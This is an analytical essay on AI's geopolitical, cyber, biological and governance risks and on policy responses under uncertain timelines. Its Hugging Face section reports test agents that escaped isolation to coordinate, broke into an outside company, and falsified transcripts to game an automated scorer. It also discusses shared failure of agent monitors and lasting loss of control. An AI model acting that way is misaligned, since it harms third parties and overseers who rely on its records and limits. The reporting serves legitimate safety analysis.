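A lead in AI is easier to steal than a lead in aircraft or submarines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable one-terabyte drive. A thief would still need chips to run it and skilled people to improve it, but would avoid the cost of training it. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI laboratories is remarkably weak.

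The possibility of theft can lower the risk of war, because a country that expects to steal its rival's best model has less reason to fear falling far behind, and so less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Better security would therefore protect a country's lead but could make its rivals more willing to attack. Weak security is also dangerous, because criminals could steal the model too.

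### Why the balance may change slowly

James Fearon doubts that AI will overturn the balance of power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a very advanced AI would probably not free a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

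An attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once to escape retaliation. If a country had 300 warheads in separate places and each strike had a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be 5%, and on average three would survive. The attacker also couldn't test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect their controls from outside networks. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, partly because a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile.

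Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and think a country with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can rule this out for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But Fearon's argument requires only that the defender have enough time to make its weapons harder to find, not that its AI be equally good. A sudden breakthrough would therefore be more dangerous than gradual progress, even if both led to the same technology.

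A false belief about AI could also cause a war. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders think it can do. Sarah Kreps concludes that a fast and open race might be safer, because a long period of uncertainty gives governments more chances to misjudge each other. Miles Brundage considers speed dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument is weaker if the fastest progress happens where outsiders can't see it, as METR's redacted report suggests.

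Ordinary military change takes time as well. An AI might design a much better drone in a week, but the army would still have to build a factory, train its soldiers and decide which existing units to give up. Fearon points out that these decisions involve people with conflicting interests, and better AI can't simply calculate an answer they will all accept. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. If he is right, rivals would have time to copy successful ideas or find defences against them. Software is an exception, because a country could use a new cyberweapon without building a factory.

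Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival much better than its influence. Few governments would risk their own cities over a trade dispute or a small piece of foreign territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He says better targeting could also help China in an attack on Taiwan, at least until the defenders adapted. A country with an AI-driven economy could also offer its partners money, medicines and computing power that its rivals couldn't match. Smaller states might then change sides without a war, and a rival's nuclear weapons would do little to stop them.

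## Could AI-enabled attacks or AI systems out of control overwhelm institutions?

AI could do great harm to a country without any government choosing to use it as a weapon. People could use it to do damage that once required expert skill, or AI systems could act against the wishes of the companies running them. Institutions coped with the incidents of both kinds in 2026. Attacks might still overwhelm them by causing damage faster than they could repair it, or by disabling the people and equipment needed for repairs.

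### Why harm could arrive before abundance

Jones argues that weak links, the essential tasks that limit total output, may speed up the harm from AI, even though they are usually a reason to expect slow change. Large economic gains require AI to automate nearly all the essential tasks, but an attacker needs to damage only one. AI that was superhuman at software engineering and mediocre at everything else might add little to growth, yet a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

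A version of the weak-links formula shows how lopsided the effects are. Suppose a sector earns 2% of all income, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If the sector's output changes to x times its normal level, total output becomes:

1 / (0.02/x + 0.98)

| Output of the sector | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Twice the normal level | +1% |
| Half the normal level | −2% |
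| A tenth of the normal level | −15% |
| A hundredth of the normal level | −66% |

The formula exaggerates the cost of a short outage, because people can postpone a payment or use cash. An attacker would also have to disable nearly the whole sector to cause the largest losses. That is hard if its companies use different software, and much easier if they all depend on the same program.

An attack can also fail at any of several steps. A criminal may have to break into a network, stay hidden, reach the right machine and keep it out of action. AI that is very good at the first step doesn't necessarily help with the others. The danger therefore grows fastest where AI can do every step, and it is closer to doing so in cyberattacks than in biological attacks.

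### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave a few major technology companies access, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software first.

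Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed a simulation that no other model had completed.

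The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending far more on the search, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. Mythos Preview found only one more minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools on it.

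Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter, which could save a lot of work. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report, confirming one real flaw takes an average of ten hours when one report in five is real, but only two and a half when four in five are.

The seven-month figure is also a rough estimate of how much time the restricted release gave defenders. If other companies stayed on the old trend, their models would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026. Seven months is long enough to repair the most important software, but probably not the many older systems whose owners rarely update them.

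### The PHP emergency

On 21 October, the foundation that maintains PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws discovered by AI. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

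*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the next day. One security research team built a working attack in less than a day. But the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than his agency had expected.

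By 26 October, there were still no public reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to break into. A large security firm had withdrawn its claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

More targeted attacks came to light three days later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cites one security firm that had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, said a suspected Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, devices that guard a network's connection to the internet. Two of them appeared to belong to a body affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that the group had used AI models. The group had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls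 to 240, partly by choosing only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and partly by choosing those that suited its attack. It had tailored the attack to one type of firewall, and many experts had said most uses of the flaws would need such tailoring.

Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show whether it did, because quick repairs and temporary closures may have prevented others, and some victims may not know that anyone broke in. Luck may also have played a part. The security company Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers but kept the method private. If criminals had built a similar tool in the first few days, closing websites would look like a sensible precaution.

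### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

Once a flaw is public, attackers race to exploit it while the owners of computers race to install the repair. Suppose a fraction u of computers never get the repair, and the number of other computers without it halves every h days. If attackers need T days to build a reliable attack, the share of computers still exposed at that point is:

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−T/h)

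The table assumes that 10% of computers never get the repair.

| Attackers need | Time to repair half of the remaining computers | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 14% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 81% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 55% |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 16% |

AI that shortens attackers' work from two weeks to a day is very dangerous if owners keep patching their systems at the old pace. Owners could undo most of that advantage by installing patches automatically within hours. But a hospital can't always restart its equipment at short notice, and a rushed patch can itself break something.

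Faster repairs don't protect the last 10% of systems. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Some devices no longer get updates from their manufacturer, so their owners have to replace them. These systems could remain vulnerable for years, and AI makes it cheaper for criminals to find and attack them.

Making software flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders. A software company can repair a flaw once for all its customers, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. Suppose defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws that AI can find, and an attacker independently finds 20 at random. The chance that at least one still works is 88%, but it falls to 18% if defenders have repaired 99%. Defenders therefore gain most from AI when they can search nearly all their code before attackers do. The experience with curl suggests that this is possible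 for well-maintained software. It is much less likely for a small firm's custom program, because the attacker may be the first to examine it carefully.

### Biological attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes real cyberattacks that used AI, including partly autonomous ones by state actors. The previous edition had treated the danger as largely hypothetical, as Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos*. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. According to the 2026 report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The report also says it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still limit people trying to make them.

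In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Writing a good plan may be much easier than carrying it out. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks used in work with viruses. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

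The trial is better evidence of what novices can do, because it tested laboratory work directly. But it lasted only eight weeks, used models that are now more than a year old, and provides little evidence about people who already have some training. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step might gain more from AI than a novice who struggles with every step.

Even modest help could matter if many people tried. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to nearly 10%. The trial found no evidence of an effect close to tenfold on novices, so the size of this risk depends heavily on how much newer models help and which people they help.

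### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

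Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the test's designers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. These agents looked for a way to cheat. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had a universal cheat within four hours but believed the automated scorer would check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the original cheat would have succeeded.

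#### What the incident shows about coordination

The agents organised themselves without human help. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed work on to further agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

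However, they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

The number of agents that took part may be the most worrying finding. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join on average. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. Copies of a model tend to make similar decisions, and these agents were also inclined to help their peers. If a company relies on some of its agents to stop the others, all of them could therefore fail together.

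The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, the kind of record people rely on to find out what an AI system has done. METR found altered results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations were small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, but METR can't rule out that it missed more sophisticated ones.

#### Was this a loss of control?

OpenAI temporarily lost control of what its agents were doing, but the incident doesn't show that AI could escape human control for good. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of their runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. To stay out of control, AI would need computing power that its owners couldn't find or shut down, and a way to keep paying for it or stealing it. Breaking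 into a company for a few days requires only some of those abilities.

METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. It also did not cover later events, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so stopping one attack did not mean that OpenAI had found the whole problem.

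Anthropic has also reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The behaviour therefore looks like a common result of current training methods, but these incidents don't show whether more capable agents would pursue larger goals or only cheat more skilfully.

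### When institutions can't recover

Institutions can recover only if they repair damage faster than new damage arrives. Suppose a country's specialists can restore 100 organisations a week after a cyberattack. They would need ten weeks to recover from a single attack that disabled 1,000 organisations. If further attacks disabled another 80 each week, clearing the backlog would take almost a year. If those attacks disabled 120 each week, the backlog would keep growing.

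An attack on the specialists could be worse than a larger attack on everyone else. If it halved their capacity to 50 organisations a week, 80 new victims a week would overwhelm them. The most dangerous targets are therefore those that every repair depends on, such as electricity, communications and backup copies of data. A bank that loses its computers for a week can reopen if it still has a record of each customer's balance, but replacing the computers won't be enough if it has also lost every copy of its records.

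AI could greatly increase institutions' capacity to repair their systems, since it can find flaws and write fixes. But an institution that relied on AI for this would struggle to recover if the AI misbehaved. If hospitals, banks and the emergency services all used the same model, switching it off would interrupt their work, while leaving it on might let it do more damage. They could recover much more easily if they kept staff who could work without it, or a second system from a different developer.

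A pandemic is harder to contain than most cyberattacks because the doctors and engineers who would respond can fall ill themselves, and deaths, unlike data losses, can never be reversed. In Jones's example, a malicious person uses AI to design a very lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three months. By the time anyone noticed the virus, it might have spread too widely for hospitals to cope.

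Lasting loss of control would be the most extreme case, because the AI could keep undoing people's attempts to regain control. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the PHP emergency came close to this, so estimates of how likely it is depend mainly on judgement about future systems.

Even a small chance of a disaster on this scale could justify spending a lot to prevent it. Jones calculates that if people value avoiding a death at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of output a year. The calculation leaves out how much the money would reduce the risk, which is easier to estimate for spare equipment and faster repairs than for preventing a loss of control that has never happened.

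## How should governments plan when the arrival date is uncertain?

Governments can prepare for transformative AI without deciding when it will arrive. For each measure, they can estimate the chance that AI arrives before the measure is ready, then check whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks on both short and long timelines. Inspecting AI companies is cheap enough to be worthwhile on both. Halting AI development makes sense only if the danger is close, so a government might prepare for a halt now and decide what evidence would justify one.

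### Laws can arrive too late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers took effect in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so some will take effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

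Even at METR's slower long-run rate, a doubling every 196 days, AI time horizons grow about a thousandfold in five years and four months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

How much a delay matters depends on the timeline. The two timelines below are only illustrations. The short one starts at the low end of the AI Futures Project's November range, and the long one roughly follows the LEAP experts' answers.

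| Chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 1% |
| 2029 | 55% | 3% |
| 2031 | 70% | 6% |
| 2036 | 85% | 15% |
| 2050 | 97% | 40% |

Suppose a government proposes a law now that takes five years to come into force. On the short timeline, there is a 70% chance that AI arrives first. Bringing it into force in one year would halve that risk, to 35%. On the long timeline, the risk is only 6% even if the law takes five years, so the government could spend the extra time improving it.

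A legislature can shorten the wait for new rules by granting a regulator general powers once and letting it update the technical details. That gives officials more discretion, so courts and the legislature would need a way to overrule them.

### Which measures are worth their cost?

Suppose a safeguard costs C. If transformative AI arrives while the safeguard is in use, it has a probability q of preventing a loss L. If p is the chance that AI arrives in that period, the safeguard is worth its cost when:

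p × q × L > C

The table applies this to four measures, using the timelines above and a possible loss of $1 trillion. The costs and success rates are invented.

| Measure | Period of use | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Expected benefit, short timeline | Expected benefit, long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in AI companies | 2028–2036 | $2 billion | 2% | $10 billion | $2.8 billion |
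| System for emergency income payments | 2030–2036 | $5 billion | 5% | $15 billion | $6 billion |
| Halt to training the best models | 2027 | $100 billion | 50% | $175 billion | $5 billion |
| Ten-year programme to train AI specialists | 2037–2050 | $10 billion | 5% | $6 billion | $12.5 billion |

The inspectors and the payment system are worth their cost on both timelines, and the halt only on the short one. The training programme is worth its cost only on the long timeline, because on the short one AI will probably arrive before the specialists are ready.

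A government can decide on the halt without choosing between the timelines. It only needs to know whether the chance of AI arriving in 2027 is above 20%, where the halt's expected benefit equals its cost. If it thought the two timelines equally likely, it would put that chance at 18% and narrowly decide against the halt.

A government could do much better by preparing for a halt and waiting for more evidence than by halting immediately. If preparation costs $3 billion and an indicator soon shows which timeline is right, halting only on the short timeline would produce an average net gain of about $34 billion, whereas halting immediately would lose an average of about $10 billion. Even if the indicator missed the short timeline half the time and gave a false alarm on the long timeline a fifth of the time, preparing would still produce an average net gain of about $6 billion.

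This kind of calculation becomes less useful when the possible loss is human extinction, because almost any measure then seems justified. A government would still have to decide which measures reduce the risk most for the money and political effort available. It should also count the harm a measure might do, including the chance that someone abuses any new power it creates.

Two timelines can't cover every possibility either. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends testing policies against varied scenarios. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

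### Measures that help on any timeline

Governments know little about how far AI companies have automated their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls for fixing this urgently. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They point out that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures companies must report.

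One proposal is for companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, computation for experiments, and computation for AI systems that do research. Those figures would help settle the dispute over whether Anthropic sped up because of AI or because it ran more experiments. They would be useful even if an intelligence explosion never happened, since they could show that progress was slowing.

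Incident reporting is already useful. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office and the public after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute doubts that the Act reliably requires such reports, and cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to similar events.

Risk reports also have to stay current as the technology changes. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June proposal that companies publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Six months may be too long if progress keeps accelerating. Requiring a new report after a certain gain in capability would avoid this problem.

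Better computer security and more technical staff in government are also worthwhile on almost any timeline. Hospitals already need protection from cybercriminals, and officials already have to judge claims about AI that they can't check themselves. Hiring is slow, and a ministry that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion would be competing with everyone else for the same few experts.

### Measures to prepare now and use later

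Some measures cost little to prepare but a lot to use. A government could pass a law on emergency income support and test the payment system, but start paying only if total pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by 3% in a year. An ordinary recession might also trigger the payments, but that would do little harm, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too.

Physical preparations need to start earlier. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Better AI wouldn't help much without a factory to make the vaccine. Governments could build spare manufacturing capacity in advance, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

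Emergency powers over AI companies are more dangerous to create. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed slowdown to hold back every company except a favoured one. A law could reduce this danger by applying the same limits to every company above a published capability threshold, letting courts review each decision, and making any order expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. These limits are much easier to write before an emergency, because nobody yet knows which company or politician would benefit from removing them.

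Other measures are hard to reverse, so governments should demand strong evidence before using them. If a country stopped training teachers because it expected AI to replace them, and that took another 20 years, the country would be short of teachers for much of that time. Borrowing heavily against an expected boom would be a similar mistake if the boom didn't come.

### What should trigger action?

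Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, contains one of the clearest published triggers for concern about automated research, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra explains, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase has to be plausibly due to AI rather than to other causes such as more computing power.

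In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows it already has. But outsiders can't settle the question, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. The answer also depends on when AI began to contribute much, because that determines which earlier years count as the baseline.

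The share of research that AI does might be easier to measure. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. However, Anthropic decides what counts as a completed piece of work, so a regulator using this figure would need its own inspectors to check a sample of that work.

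Governments that wait for certainty could respond far too late. Chan and colleagues use estimates of how quickly research effort improves AI to calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, in the 90 days a government took to respond, AI would advance as much as it now does in about two and a half years. A trigger for government action therefore has to work early, when the evidence is still ambiguous and false alarms are more likely.

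Governments could match their response to the strength of the evidence. An estimate that AI had sped up research by 40% might trigger an inspection and monthly reports. If the inspectors confirmed that the pace of research had doubled, the government could limit the use of new models in research. A false alarm at the inspection stage would do very little harm.

Incidents can also act as triggers. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in. An incident is harder to dismiss than a contested estimate, but it may come too late to prevent serious harm. Tests could give an earlier warning. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for pausing development based on test results, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently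 dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" is much harder, and companies will have more reason to dispute the threshold once a profitable model is close to it.

### Five proposals and what they assume

Recent proposals differ mainly in how soon they would slow AI down. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare, as do the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a US law that would set speed limits. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a treaty between the United States and China. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency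 of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact".

| Proposal | Main action | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown | Automated research might outrun people's ability to control AI |
| Chan and colleagues | Monitor automated research and prepare limits and emergency plans | Governments would have too little time to prepare once an intelligence explosion began |
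| Amodei's law | Limit how quickly new models can help build the next ones | AI is already speeding up research, and extra time would make AI safer |
| Plan A | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by treaty | Superintelligence is close, and each country can check that the other is complying |
| Manchester Compact | Agree that people must always control AI | AI could escape human direction, and governments would keep a shared promise |

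Someone who doubts that AI will soon do most jobs could still support any of these except perhaps Plan A, because most of them depend mainly on AI research becoming automated. Even a modest chance of an intelligence explosion is enough to justify the preparations, whereas Plan A is hard to justify unless that chance is high.

#### Preparing to slow down

The open letter's 1,224 signatories ask the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

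Mowshowitz thinks the cautious wording was wise because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risks are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, objects that it understates the threat of human extinction. He also argues that security measures would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves, so they may find it much harder to agree on when to slow down than on whether to prepare for a slowdown.

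The Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Governments could support such principles on any timeline. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated the principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. If negotiations took all of 2027 and Britain began drafting its law only afterwards, the law would probably come too late on the short timeline. Britain could draft it during the negotiations instead.

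#### A speed limit on automated research

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He proposes that companies assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

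Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait could grow over time. The table shows how many successive models a company could develop in a year if each had to wait before helping to build the next, and work on the next stopped during the wait.

| Time to develop a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
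|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 days | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect at an ordinary pace and a large effect during an intelligence explosion. This makes it attractive when the timeline is uncertain, because it slows companies least if progress turns out to be slow. It would slow them by less than the table shows, because they could keep using older models for research. Companies might also release many small improvements so that no single model counts as "much stronger", so the law would have to count the total gain across releases.

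Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time well. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Chan and colleagues say governments could fund safety research if companies had too little incentive to do it.

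#### A treaty to delay superintelligence

Plan A would allow much more time but require much more cooperation. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the main steps. The United States and China would declare their computing power and temporarily stop training new models. Training would resume after long negotiations. Companies would then publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but keep the weights private. New Chinese data centres would be in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them.

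Even with this slowdown, the economy would double roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments that adopted Plan A would still need income support and a new tax system within a few years.

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt because it expects any treaty to fail eventually, and it argues that cautious progress under a treaty is better than a sudden race after one collapses. But the risk of collapse is also a problem for Plan A if timelines are long. If superintelligence were still far away in 2040, the two countries would have to maintain intrusive inspections for decades. The new data centres would also make a renewed race more dangerous if countries failed to destroy the chips.

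China's willingness to join is also uncertain. The scenario gives the United States a significant lead in 2029, which makes a deal more attractive to China. But the best public Chinese models are now only about four months behind, so China might see less need for a deal. However, a small gap would make equal limits easier for both governments to accept, since neither would be giving up a decisive advantage.

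### Are AI companies trying to protect themselves?

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection that applies even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf doubts that it should set the pace for everyone.

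Some rules would protect large companies much more than other rules would. Audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $65 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would mostly burden the leading companies and give others time to catch up. Amodei's speed limit is therefore less open to the charge of protecting large companies than a licence for every developer would be.

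A plan's details still deserve suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI described in far more detail how federal rules would override state laws than how dangerous capabilities would be measured or who would assess them. A legislature that adopted such a plan as written could override existing state rules before the new system worked.

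*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also argues companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has partly accepted this by adopting its own wait and delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But its wait is only about a fifth as long as the one Amodei wants in law, which suggests that competition limits what a company will do alone. Amodei says some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

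Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. They may have expected the rules to protect it, or thought that six weeks hardly mattered, so the rise is weak evidence of regulatory capture.

### Should governments concentrate on short timelines?

The best argument for concentrating on short timelines is that extra work matters more when little other work has been done. Suppose 1,000 people would prepare for AI over one year on a short timeline, and 10,000 people would prepare over 15 years on a long one. That is 1,000 person-years of work on the short timeline and 150,000 on the long one. If the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total, an extra person-year is worth 150 times as much on the short timeline. Even if the short timeline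 had only a 5% chance of being right, the expected value of working on it would be about eight times as high.

That advantage can easily disappear, because many projects can't succeed in a year. If an extra person-year achieved only a tenth as much on the short timeline, working on the long one would become slightly better. The argument is therefore strongest for work that people can finish quickly, such as writing an emergency plan or agreeing on a reporting form.

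False alarms can also damage officials' credibility. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. If politicians reorganise budgets around a 2027 arrival and little happens, they may ignore a better-founded warning in 2032. Even if a forecast accurately gives transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by a certain date, it probably won't arrive by then. Officials could protect their credibility by publishing the probability and explaining which measures would still be useful if AI took longer.

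Haste can produce bad rules that last. A legislature might define dangerous AI by the amount of computation used in training, and better algorithms could then make that limit meaningless. It might also give a president emergency powers that remain long after the emergency. Expiry dates and scheduled reviews help with both problems, though a review every three years would be too slow if AI research were accelerating.

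Some of the most useful work takes a long time, and a government that thinks only about the next two years will never begin it. In the earlier example, the specialist training programme failed on the short timeline but was worth its cost on the long one. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a 16-year-old who becomes interested in the subject now will be 40 by then, and could be in charge of inspecting it.
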